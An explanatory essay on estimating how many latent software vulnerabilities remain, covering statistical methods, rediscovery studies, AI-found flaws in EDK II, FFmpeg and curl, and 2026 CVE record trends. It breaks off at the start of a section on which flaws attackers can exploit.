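Before AI systems were used to look for vulnerabilities, published estimates of the chance that someone else would find a given one within a year ranged from about 6% to 20%. These figures help estimate how many flaws remain. If two searchers examine the same code separately and report mostly the same flaws, there are probably few others that they could find. The less their reports overlap, the more there probably are.

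### Estimating a total from the overlap

Suppose one searcher finds 40 flaws in a project, another finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second searcher found 12 of the first searcher's 40, or 30%. If those 40 are typical, the second searcher's 30 flaws are about 30% of all the flaws in the project, so the total is about 100.

Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake:

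total ≈ first catch × second catch ÷ overlap

In the example, 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The two searchers found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain.

With only three flaws in common, the estimate rises to 400 but becomes much less certain, because chance has a large effect on a small overlap. The estimate would have been 1,200 with one shared flaw and 200 with six. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, although the total is probably large compared with the number each searcher found.

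The method works only if the code stays the same between the searches, both searchers report everything they find, and someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. It also assumes that a flaw the first searcher found is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second search, which is usually wrong for software.

### A shared taste for easy flaws

Imagine a project with 50 easy flaws and 150 hard ones. Each of two searchers has a 60% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 4% chance of finding any hard one. Each finds about 36 flaws, of which 30 are easy. They have about 18 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the estimate is

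36 × 36 ÷ 18.2 ≈ 71

The project actually has 200 flaws. The two searchers often find the same ones because the same flaws are easy for both, so their overlap is little evidence about the 150 hard flaws.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a project has 100 flaws, half in its network code and half in its file-reading code. One searcher finds 50% of the network flaws and 10% of the file-reading flaws, and the second searcher does the reverse. Each finds 30, but both find only five of the same flaws, which gives an estimate of 180.

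Both errors follow from the same expression. If p is the first searcher's chance of finding a particular flaw and q is the second's, then

estimate ≈ true total × (average p × average q) ÷ average of (p × q)

The estimate is too low when the flaws that are easy for one searcher tend to be easy for the other, because this makes the average of p × q large. It is too high when the searchers have opposite strengths.

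Two runs of the same AI model are an extreme case of searchers that tend to find the same kinds of flaws. Most of the defects in Momeu and Sen's three AI audits were found more than once, but a different system might still find many others in the same library.

### Rediscovery before AI search

Researchers first measured rediscovery, which occurs when two parties independently find the same vulnerability, to inform a debate about whether governments should keep vulnerabilities secret. An intelligence agency that keeps a vulnerability secret can continue to use it, but leaves everyone else exposed if an adversary finds it too.

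Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from a private collection for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report. In a talk on the work, Ablon defined the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. After one year, others had found about 5.7% of the collection. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the rate at under 1% after 90 days and 40% over the life of the data, which ran from 2002 to 2016 according to CyberScoop. Ablon was surprised that the rates were so low, according to Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power*.

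The 5.7% figure covers one year and shouldn't be extended to other periods. A constant risk of 5.7% a year would mean about 1.4% after 90 days and 56% after 14 years, both higher than RAND found. It would also mean an average exploit life of about 17 years, but RAND put the average at 6.9. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon also warn that the choice of interval can change the percentage considerably.

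Herr, Schneier and Morris found much higher rates the same year in *Taking Stock*. They used more than 4,300 vulnerabilities reported to major software projects, including Chrome, Firefox and Android. Between 15% and 20% had at least two independent finders within a year. Within 90 days, the share was about 20% for Android, compared with less than 1% for RAND's collection.

Much of the gap probably arises because the two studies compared different kinds of searchers. Herr and colleagues measured the overlap among people who report flaws to vendors. Those people often use similar fuzzers, read the same recent changes and compete for the same bounties, so the same flaws tend to be easy for all of them to find. RAND measured the overlap between a private group and everyone who publishes. An exploit loses most of its value when someone reports the flaw it uses, so such a group has a reason to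 look where others don't.

The studies also define rediscovery differently. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public, so a second attacker who kept it secret wouldn't appear in the data. Lawfare makes the related point that RAND's question doesn't quite match the one that most concerns critics of government secrecy. The other study required only a second report to the vendor. Vendors also try to fix reported flaws, which leaves less time for someone else to find them. If those flaws had stayed open for a full year, as RAND's could, the gap between the studies might have been even wider.

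Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, disagreed with RAND's findings. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three. He also said that the security industry had been growing fast and that disclosures had become much more common in the previous five years or so. If he is right, data going back to 2002 would understate even the 2017 rate of rediscovery.

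These figures can be used to estimate the number of latent flaws, with RAND's collection as the first sample and everything the public finds in the following year as the second. If the collection was typical, the public finds about 5.7% of all comparable flaws in a year, so a project with 100 public finds a year would have about 1,750 latent flaws. The steady-state formula gives 410 using the average lifetime of 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, and 100 using Brown's one-year shelf life.

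The 1,750 figure is probably too high, since the private group had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. But the 410 figure leaves out flaws that nobody ever reports, so the true number could be well above 410.

### The EDK II flaw that two AI systems found

All these estimates predate AI-driven search, which may have made rediscovery more common. The best-documented case is a critical flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware (the software that runs first when a computer switches on). The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) gives most of the history.

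A developer introduced the error in April 2008, in code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. In November 2010 another change carried it into the code for IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, so early reports called the flaw 16 years old. An attacker who could reach a machine while it was starting over a network could crash it and, in some cases, take control before the operating system loaded. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the severity 9.5 out of 10.

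Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that, according to Anthropic, maintainers had revised this code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other vulnerabilities in the same package. But the package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among the unmaintained packages that needed attention.

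Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a report, the system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw from the source code alone, without crash records or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers.

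The two companies had arranged to keep the flaw secret until January 2027. But in September the firmware supplier AMI publicly posted a proposed fix and a description of the problem, according to the Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). TianoCore merged a fix on October 15. An advisory followed on October 22, after the finders learned of AMI's post, and the flaw became widely known.

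The dates, which come from the companies, suggest that the discoveries were independent. Anthropic says it found the flaw in early September, the same month as AMI's post, and the finders seem to have noticed that post only later. Faisal's article says the discoveries came within weeks of each other, but May and early September are about four months apart.

That gap is important because slow repairs make rediscovery more likely and easier to observe. If TianoCore had published a fix in June, Anthropic's model would have read corrected code and would not have found the flaw, and nobody would have learned that two systems could find it.

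Google's and Anthropic's AI systems separately found the same 18-year-old UEFI boot bug, which Anthropic took as a warning that others with similar tools could have found it too. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that the project's maintainers now see little benefit in keeping such finds secret, because another AI system can easily rediscover them. Secrecy still gives maintainers time to make repairs, and firmware repairs need a lot of time. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

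The fact that two systems found the same flaw is a very weak basis for concluding that EDK II has few such flaws left. If each company had found ten flaws in EDK II, with only one in common, the estimated total would be about 100, and if each had found 50, it would be 2,500.

The case is also a biased sample, because two companies finding the same flaw is more newsworthy than two companies finding different ones. Both also had good reasons to examine network code in a neglected package that had already produced nine vulnerabilities, so they were more likely to find the same flaw there than in a randomly chosen part of EDK II.

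### Estimating a total when the first catch is gone

Projects usually fix the flaws one searcher finds before the next search begins, so there is no overlap to count. Ecologists have a similar problem when they remove fish from a lake instead of tagging and releasing them. They estimate the population from how much the catch falls from one pass to the next.

Suppose a search finds 40 flaws, the project fixes them all, and an equally good search then finds 30. Had the project fixed nothing, the second search should also have found about 40. The missing ten are the flaws it would have found again, so they stand in for the overlap in the capture-recapture formula:

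total ≈ first catch² ÷ (first catch − second catch)

This gives 40² ÷ 10 = 160 flaws. The first search found 40 of the 160 and the second found 30 of the remaining 120, a quarter each time. About 90 flaws would be left.

The removal estimate has the same weakness as capture-recapture. In the imaginary project with 50 easy flaws and 150 hard ones, the first search would find about 36 and the second about 18. The formula again gives 71, because the easy flaws are removed quickly, which makes it look as if few flaws of any kind are left. After five searches, the project would have fixed about 77 flaws, more than the estimated total, and each further search would still find about five.

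If the second catch is as large as the first, the formula divides by zero, and if the second is larger, the result is negative. In either case, the project still has a finite number of flaws, but the two catches set no upper limit on it.

### Repeated searches of FFmpeg

AI tools have searched the video library FFmpeg for flaws unusually often in a short time. Google and Anthropic scanned it in the first half of 2026. The security startup depthfirst then found 21 flaws for about $1,000. In late July, AISLE found 21 more issues, six of which received CVE records. In August it found another seven, each with its own CVE record.

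| Searches compared | First catch | Second catch | Removal estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| depthfirst, then AISLE in July (all flaws) | 21 | 21 | None |
| AISLE in July, then August (all flaws) | 21 | 7 | About 32 |
| AISLE in July, then August (CVE records only) | 6 | 7 | None |

The formula suggests that only three or four more flaws remained within AISLE's reach, based on all 28 found in its two searches. However, there is no sign of a decline when only the flaws with CVE records are counted.

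The entire drop was in flaws without CVE records, which fell from 15 in July to none in August. A single search is unlikely to have used up the lesser flaws while leaving the more serious ones as common as before. More likely, AISLE was looking for or reporting different things the second time. It also disclosed the August flaws through another company, VulnCheck, and that may have affected which ones received records.

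The CVE counts are too small to be any more reliable. If the August search had found five recorded flaws instead of seven, the formula would have given a total of 36.

One of the seven flaws found in August had been in FFmpeg since 2007, and AISLE says that three had been there for at least nine years. These flaws were therefore already there during the earlier searches, which either missed them or didn't cover that part of the code.

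FFmpeg's structure makes the second explanation plausible. It supports a huge range of video, audio and streaming formats, each with its own code. AISLE describes the August flaws as coming from less-traveled parts, and the July flaws were in different components, such as those for reading subtitles and for decoding video on graphics hardware. If a team moves to a new component for each search, the number of flaws it finds may stay level for a long time, even if it finds nearly all the flaws in each component. The number will fall only when the team starts running out of new components.

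### One flaw in curl, then eighteen

A single search of curl, the data transfer tool, gave a misleading impression of how many flaws remained. On May 11, 2026, Stenberg, who leads the project, announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one confirmed vulnerability. The announcement set off a wave of research, according to AISLE (2026), and the June 24 release fixed 18 vulnerabilities with CVE records, the most in curl's history.

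AISLE says it found six of the 18. The next most successful AI company found three, and researchers using models from Anthropic and OpenAI found one each. Everyone else found the other seven. The ranking is AISLE's own, but the project issued the CVE records.

At least one of the flaws in the June release had been in curl since March 2001, so it was there when Mythos searched. Yet someone who saw only the Mythos result could reasonably have thought curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities.

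The removal formula doesn't work for a catch of one followed by a catch of 18, because the two searches were too different. The first was one model's scan, and the second was about six weeks of work by many people with many tools. Comparing AISLE's own results over time is somewhat fairer. It found five vulnerabilities with CVE records in the autumn of 2025 and six in June 2026, so its catch hadn't fallen either. But AISLE probably improved its system in between, and curl's developers kept changing the code.

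The wave of reports in May and June could have been an excellent test of overlap, because many groups were searching much the same code at the same time. But AISLE's tally doesn't show overlap, since it assigns each vulnerability to a single finder no matter how many groups reported it.

### Tools, effort and scope

The removal estimate assumes that both searches took the same effort. Suppose a team finds 40 flaws in 100 hours and, after the project has fixed them, another 40 in 200 hours. The simple formula gives no total because the second search found as many flaws as the first. Adjusting for the longer second search gives a total of about 105, with about 25 left. If the second search takes less effort than the first, the formula underestimates the total, and a project can seem nearly free of flaws because the team stopped early.

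Few companies publish the figures needed for this correction. The $1,000 figure from depthfirst is useful, but AISLE's announcements about FFmpeg give no cost or running time for either batch. Dollar costs can also mislead when the price of running a model is changing quickly. AISLE argues that small, cheap models now handle much of the work. If so, $1,000 would buy far more searching than it did a year earlier.

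Better tools have much the same effect as extra effort, but are harder to correct for. If a new model also recognizes kinds of flaws that the old one couldn't, there are more flaws it can find, and the earlier finds are of little use in estimating how many.

Differences in scope affect both methods. Teams that examine different components will rarely find the same flaw, even if only a few remain in each component, but teams that start with the code most exposed to attackers will often find the same one, however many are left elsewhere. For example, two capable groups examining the same small piece of code found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other.

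### Unfixed reports as a test

The best place to measure overlap now may be among the many flaws that AI systems have reported but projects have not yet fixed. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2, and knew of fixes for only 629. Most of the other 4,458 were probably still in the code, where other searchers could find them.

Maintainers are well placed to count how often separate searchers find the same flaw, since they see reports that never become public. Suppose Anthropic has reported 20 flaws that a project hasn't yet fixed, and another group, which hasn't seen those reports, finds 15. If six flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50. Such duplicates usually go unpublished, because a company gains little by announcing a flaw that someone else has already reported.

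Such a count would still favor easy flaws, especially if both groups used similar models. Maintainers could check for this by counting separately for each kind of flaw and each part of the code, and by comparing pairs of searchers that use different methods, such as an AI system and a fuzzer. If very different searchers kept reporting the same flaws, that would be much better evidence that the code has few flaws than agreement between two language models. Repairs also limit how much overlap can be counted, because later searches can't find a flaw that has already been fixed.

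## Does finding and fixing flaws use up the supply?

Fixing a vulnerability leaves one fewer in that version of a program, as long as the fix doesn't add another. But in a project that is still growing, the supply shrinks only if developers remove flaws faster than they add them. An early study of four operating systems found no clear sign that the supply was shrinking. A later study found a slow decline in flaws in OpenBSD's older code. The public records of 2026 show no decline yet.

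### Sparse or dense vulnerabilities

The question became part of a policy dispute in 2014, soon after Heartbleed. *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, by the security specialist Schneier (2014), described a debate over whether US military and intelligence agencies should stockpile vulnerabilities or disclose them so that vendors could fix them. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2014), he wrote that the answer "hinges on how vulnerabilities are distributed in software". If vulnerabilities are sparse, people can find and fix most of them, so every fix improves security. If they are plentiful, which Schneier thought "seems to be true", fixing one leaves attackers many others.

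OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities the Search for Buried Treasure and the US Government* quotes another specialist, Dan Geer, on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Geer argued that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand "has no detectable value". He thought vulnerabilities were sparse enough for the US government to buy them all and have them fixed.

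Geer's arithmetic treats all flaws as equally useful to attackers. Suppose a program has 6,000 flaws, but 60 of them are so easy to find that they make up 90% of what attackers discover. Fixing those 60 would leave 99% of the flaws but remove most of the danger, at least until attackers put in more effort. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes Schneier making a similar point, that vulnerabilities are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing many of the easy ones helps a great deal.

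### No clear decline in four operating systems

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) was an early attempt to measure depletion, a lasting fall in the number of latent flaws. Rescorla reasoned that a release of a program has a fixed set of flaws, so if people are using up that set, reports about the release should become rarer as it ages.

Rescorla tested this on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities each. He fitted lines and curves to the number of reports for each system and found no statistically significant trend. He then grouped flaws from a wider range of programs by the year they first appeared. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in reports.

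When Rescorla combined all 1,391 of those flaws, older ones turned up less often. This overstates depletion, because the data covered only a few years and a new program can't have old flaws. Even so, the fitted curve implies that it took about 2.8 years to find half of the flaws. (The paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) For the most severe flaws alone, it took about 3.1 years, so people weren't using those up any faster.

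Rescorla concluded that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, but they couldn't rule out a fairly rapid decline either. The best-fitting line sloped downward for three of the four operating systems. For FreeBSD, the best-fitting curve implied an average flaw lifetime of about three years, with a standard error nearly as large. Because there were so few flaws per system, the result is weak evidence for an endless supply.

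Rescorla also used the result to question whether disclosing flaws does any good. Disclosure tells attackers about a flaw while many machines still lack the fix. Let C₁ be the cost of the attacks that follow disclosure, C₂ the cost of secret attacks before it, and p the chance that criminals would have found the flaw themselves. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₁

If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, disclosing a flaw does more good than harm only when the chance that criminals would find the same flaw is above two thirds. With a huge supply of flaws, that chance is tiny, and disclosure does more harm than good. Rescorla therefore suggested putting less effort into finding routine flaws and more into installing fixes.

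The argument is weaker now that anyone can use AI tools to search the same code. The EDK II case suggests that separate searchers may find the same flaw more often. If they do, p rises, and so does the value of fixing a flaw before someone else finds it.

### A slow decline in OpenBSD

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with more accurate dates for when flaws were introduced. Rescorla had relied on lists of affected versions, which are often incomplete and so make flaws look younger than they are. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each flaw back through the source code. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long given priority to security, so if finding and fixing flaws made no difference there, it probably made none elsewhere.

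Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in the 7.5 years from May 1998 to November 2005, 87 (62%) were already in the code at the start of that period. At least 61% of the lines in the last version were also unchanged from 1998, so the 62% figure doesn't show that the original code was worse than code added later.

Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. But discovery was slow, and people took 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws reported during the study. The true median time to discovery is longer, because the count started in 1998 even for older flaws and left out any that nobody had found by 2005. The TCP flaw that Anthropic's model found in 2026 also dates from 1998, so it was in OpenBSD for nearly the whole study.

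The study's table of when flaws entered and left the code shows how much new flaws offset this progress. The table covers 15 versions released about six months apart, and the totals below leave out the middle one.

| Flaws fixed or reported during | In the original code | Added later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven versions | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Last seven versions | 29 | 31 | 60 |

The number of old flaws fell by almost half, but the total fell by only 18%. Looking only at the total could make fixing flaws seem barely helpful.

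Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline in reported flaws may reflect fading interest. They also counted closely related reports as one flaw, which they warn may make the supply of flaws appear to shrink faster than it did.

Seven statistical models were used to estimate what share of the original flaws had been found, but only one predicted the data acceptably. Its estimate was 67.6%, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. That estimate is doubtful because the model's rate of reports falls in proportion to 1/(1 + ct), where t is time and c is a constant, so the total number of reports never levels off. Over another 7.5 years, the model predicts about 50 more reports, which is more than the 42 flaws supposedly left.

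### Does older code have fewer flaws?

Google reported in 2024 that the density of vulnerabilities in Android's code falls as the code gets older. We would expect this if people gradually fix the flaws in code that no longer changes. If flaws last 4.1 years on average, as Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, and their lifetimes are exponentially distributed, then about 30% of the original flaws would remain after five years, and new code would have 3.4 times the density of flaws.

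If most flaws are in new code, the best way to reduce the supply is to write new code more safely and leave the old code to mature. Android's developers did this by writing more new code in memory-safe languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues. A drop this large is hard to explain without a fall in new memory errors, although a rise in other kinds of flaws could also have lowered the share.

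The density of flaws in old code is harder to interpret because it includes only known flaws. The old kernel drivers that produced so many CVE records in 2026 would have seemed to have few flaws a few years earlier.

### In what sense are vulnerabilities unlimited?

Some researchers argue from theory that the supply can never run out. Spring starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A procedure that could label every state reached by any program as secure or insecure would have to determine whether the list of states ends, and therefore whether the program stops. No such procedure can exist. Spring also cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every nontrivial question about what programs do.

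These results don't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but Spring argues that the limit makes no practical difference. The number of possible states for a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits, and a program connected to the internet can keep receiving new data forever. Spring concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is "essentially unlimited in practice".

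The first part of the argument is sound, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. A question can have a small answer even if no general method can find it. In the halting problem, for example, each answer is just yes or no. People can also still prove things about particular programs under these theorems, and Spring accepts that specialized tools prove specific properties of specific systems.

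The number of possible states isn't a good guide to the number of flaws. An attacker could trigger Heartbleed with many false lengths and any contents of memory, so there were an enormous number of insecure states, but a fix of a few lines removed them all.

Spring's paper also gives a better reason to expect new vulnerabilities in old code. Whether a behavior is a vulnerability depends on what the owner forbids, which differs between organizations and changes over time. For example, a server that looks up internet addresses may be meant to answer anyone or only local users. A program can therefore gain vulnerabilities even if nobody changes it, as Bash did with Shellshock.

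Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, try to settle the dispute with an example. They wrote a 622-line program, the Vulnerability Factory, that contains 11 deliberate flaws. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more, so after k runs there are

11 + 5k

vulnerabilities. With no limit on k, the total grows without end. On an ordinary computer, the program's counter would run out after about 10.7 billion flaws, but the proof is about an ideal machine.

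Although the modules all repeat the same five mistakes, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that each flaw could have its own record under the CVE rules, because each module is a separate component that someone could fix without touching the others. Even if they are right, deleting the part of the program that writes new modules would stop the supply of flaws at once. The total is infinite because the program never stops adding code, so the proof is little help in estimating how many flaws are in a program that has stopped growing.

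Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos write that for a particular well-engineered program, "it may still be possible to find and patch all vulnerabilities". The "abundance" in their title refers to the share of each kind of flaw across all software, which they expect to change as programming languages do.

A single release of a program contains a fixed amount of code, so it has a finite number of flaws, only some of them severe. If people keep using it in the same way and fixes add no new flaws, each fix leaves fewer flaws. But the total could still be too large for anyone to notice progress. If a program has 10,000 latent flaws and people fix 20 a year, 98% of them will remain after ten years.

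### The balance of inflow, discovery and removal

A simple model keeps track of these changes. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, developed it for company networks, but it also fits an open-source project. It separates latent flaws from the backlog, which consists of flaws that someone has reported but nobody has fixed:

change in latent flaws = new flaws − discoveries − other removals

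change in backlog = discoveries − fixes

"Other removals" are flaws that disappear without anyone finding them, for example when developers delete old code. If every discovery is real, adding the two lines gives the change in the total number of unfixed flaws:

change in total = new flaws − fixes − other removals

Finding a flaw moves it from the latent group to the backlog without changing the total number of flaws in the code. The flaw stays there until a fix or another change removes it.

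In the earlier example, a project has 410 latent flaws, developers add 100 a year, and a new method suddenly finds each flaw five times as fast. That example assumed that developers fixed each flaw as soon as it was found. The table shows what happens if they can fix only 100 or 150 a year.

| End of year | Latent flaws | Backlog with 100 fixes a year | Backlog with 150 fixes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
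| Start | 410 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 179 | 231 | 181 |
| 2 | 111 | 299 | 199 |
| 3 | 90 | 320 | 170 |
| 5 | 83 | 327 | 77 |
| 7 | 82 | 328 | 0 |

With 100 fixes a year, the project still has 410 unfixed flaws after seven years. The new method has made most of them known but has not reduced the total. With 150 fixes a year, the backlog is gone by the end of year seven, but 82 latent flaws remain because developers keep adding new ones. Faghani likewise distinguishes a temporary shock, as discovery depletes the old flaws, from a lasting floor set by new ones.

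Removing code can lower that floor even when nobody knows whether the code has flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which building Linux kernels with only the features each user needed removed 50 to 85% of the code an attacker could reach. In OpenSSH, a remote login program, a company used an AI model to remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in.

### Flaws added by fixes and by AI-written code

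Lbath and colleagues note that about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in Li and Paxson's study failed to remove the vulnerability completely. In the project with 100 new flaws and 100 fixes a year, seven failed fixes a year would make the total grow by seven annually.

AI-written fixes could make this better or worse. In one test described by Lbath and colleagues, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while fixing bugs. Better systems seem to do well in practice. OpenAI reported that only 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a service for selected partners, were later rolled back. But developers usually roll back a change because it breaks something they notice, so the rollback rate is unlikely to reflect new latent flaws.

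There is even less evidence about new features written with AI. Lbath and colleagues measured how many vulnerabilities people disclosed, how old they were and how fast vendors fixed them, but not how many came from AI-written code. If AI tools let a project's developers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the inflow doubles. In the model, the long-run number of latent flaws then doubles too, unless discovery also speeds up. If the AI-written code has half as many flaws per line, the inflow stays the same. Researchers therefore need to measure both flaws per line and the amount of code written, because a tool that writes safer code can still add more flaws in total if it increases output enough.

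The answer will also take time to appear in public records. Flaws last several years on average, so by the end of 2027 people would normally have found only a fraction of those added in 2026. AI checks before release could shorten that delay or stop many of the flaws from entering the code.

### What the records of 2026 show

The best evidence on whether AI-driven search has begun to use up the supply of flaws comes from Lbath and colleagues, who examined more than 300,000 CVE records published since 2018. There were 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number was still rising in October 2026, when it reached 16,949, compared with 4,302 in January.

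The share of records rated High or Critical in severity also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The increase remained when the comparison covered only the same organizations and the same kinds of flaws.

Much of the 6- to 11-fold rise in severe bugs at least ten years old came from growth in records of all kinds, which by October were appearing about 4.3 times as fast as in 2025. But old bugs' share of the records with known ages also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. If searchers were running out of old flaws, this share should be falling. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the records "show no sign of exhaustion so far".

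This conclusion depends on a small part of the data because few records outside the Linux kernel include the bug's age. Projects that record when a flaw began may also differ from those that don't. Lbath and colleagues count age from the first release containing the bug, which is later than the commit that added it.

It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to AI. Records that name an AI system as the finder increased from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That is less than 3% of the 2026 total, but most records don't name any tool, so the true share must be higher. Six organizations, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, accounted for two thirds of the rise, so changes in how they assign numbers could have a large effect.

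Two other changes fit the view that AI tools are responsible for much of the increase. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software, whereas the largest yearly increase since 2019 had been 1.3 times. Outside organizations published 1.6 times as many. Vendors always had access to their own code, so something must have made it easier to search or given them a reason to look. In 2026, 70% of credits went to people or groups that no earlier record had credited, up from 51% the year before, so finding a vulnerability no longer seems to require long experience.

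None of this shows that vulnerabilities are dense, because a finite stock would also produce a surge, including many old flaws, when search suddenly improves. The records show only that ten months of AI-driven search wasn't enough to use up most of what it could find. Repeated AI searches of FFmpeg and curl haven't shown a clear decline in findings either.

### Reports that nobody fixes

Whether the total is falling depends on fixes. The shares collected by Lbath and colleagues vary enormously with how a report reaches the developers:

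| Program | How reports reach developers | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected individually | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected individually | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Selected individually | 62 | 58% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of the project's own testing | 23,907 | 71% |
| Syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
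| Patch the Planet, run by the company Trail of Bits | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI system | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Projects fixed 58 to 94% of the flaws in the first four rows but only 5 to 26% of those sent in bulk. Syzbot's fix rate was already low before AI-driven search began, so bulk reports were a problem even then.

The method of delivery may not be the cause. Lbath and colleagues point out that the programs differ in the software they search and in the severity and validity of their reports. They also differ in how much time developers have had to make fixes. Project Zero's reports were up to three years old when the fixes were counted, while many of Anthropic's were only months old. Some of the 95% of Anthropic's directly sent reports that projects hadn't fixed will probably lead to fixes later, and others may turn out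 to be invalid.

Developers seem to keep up with repairs better when they search their own code. Lbath and colleagues cite three vendors, including Mozilla and Google's Chrome team, that shipped many times their usual number of security fixes after scanning their own software. These vendors have the staff to make the repairs, whereas a volunteer project that receives hundreds of outside reports usually doesn't.

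The median time from report to release in the Zero Day Initiative's advisories has barely changed since 2016. That seems to suggest that fixing hasn't become a bottleneck, but the median includes only flaws that vendors fixed. If vendors fixed a smaller share of flaws, but fixed those as quickly as before, the median wouldn't change.

Organizations are already falling behind on installing fixes. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from Verizon and Qualys on flaws that attackers were known to be using. The median time organizations took to close such a flaw stayed at nine days, while the workload grew by 78%. The share of these flaws they had fully dealt with fell from 38% in 2024 to 26% in 2025.

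Sistany also argues that unfixed flaws aren't a random sample of those found. Developers tend to make the easy repairs first, which leaves flaws in a program's basic design that would take a major change to remove. These design flaws are often valuable to attackers. There are many exceptions. For example, a memory error in code that reads untrusted files can be both dangerous and easy to fix. Sistany offers no measurements, but if the pattern is common, a project could fix 80% of its reported flaws and remove much less than 80% of the danger.

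AI systems may relieve the bottleneck by writing fixes as well as finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one program. Someone still has to review each patch, release it and adapt it to older versions. Sistany expects those steps to limit progress even if writing a patch costs almost nothing.

### Will the surge end?

Some practitioners expect the surge to pass once AI systems have swept through existing code. Others think fixing flaws one at a time will never be enough. Lbath and colleagues place Stenberg, who leads curl, in the second group, along with Alex Gaynor, who wrote the July 2026 essay *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. Views also differ on who will benefit. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time, while others report that people are finding flaws faster than projects can fix them.

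Lbath and colleagues also sketch a scenario in which the surge peaks and then declines, with the number of AI-credited records halving every 10 to 24 months. They placed the peak where three practitioners expect the surge to end, and based the later decline on what happened after earlier audits and the arrival of fuzzing, so the scenario isn't independent support for the optimists. Up to September 2026, AI-credited records had been growing 8.8-fold a year.

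A surge in vulnerability reports can end while many flaws remain, so forecasts that it will end don't have to assume that vulnerabilities are sparse, as Lbath and colleagues write that they do. In the example with 410 latent flaws, the yearly finds return to 100 within a few years, even though the code still contains 82 latent flaws and perhaps a large backlog. The surge would end the same way if the project also had thousands of flaws that the new method couldn't recognize. The optimists could therefore be right that the surge will pass, and Gaynor could also be right that it will leave many flaws in the software.

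## How many of the remaining flaws could an attacker use?

An attacker could probably use only a small share of the remaining flaws, but nobody has measured it. Public records show attacks on about 1% of recently disclosed vulnerabilities. That is a minimum for the usable share, because attackers leave many usable flaws alone. The share can also rise as people and AI models get better at exploiting flaws, so a bug that looks harmless today may prove critical years later.

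### From a flaw to a usable one

An attacker who wants to take over a computer needs a flaw that passes four tests:

1. The attacker can reach it. Something the attacker controls, such as a file or a web request, has to get to the faulty code and trigger the error. The twenty-year-old OpenSSL flaw mostly failed this test because the usual ways of encoding a curve couldn't carry the bad value.
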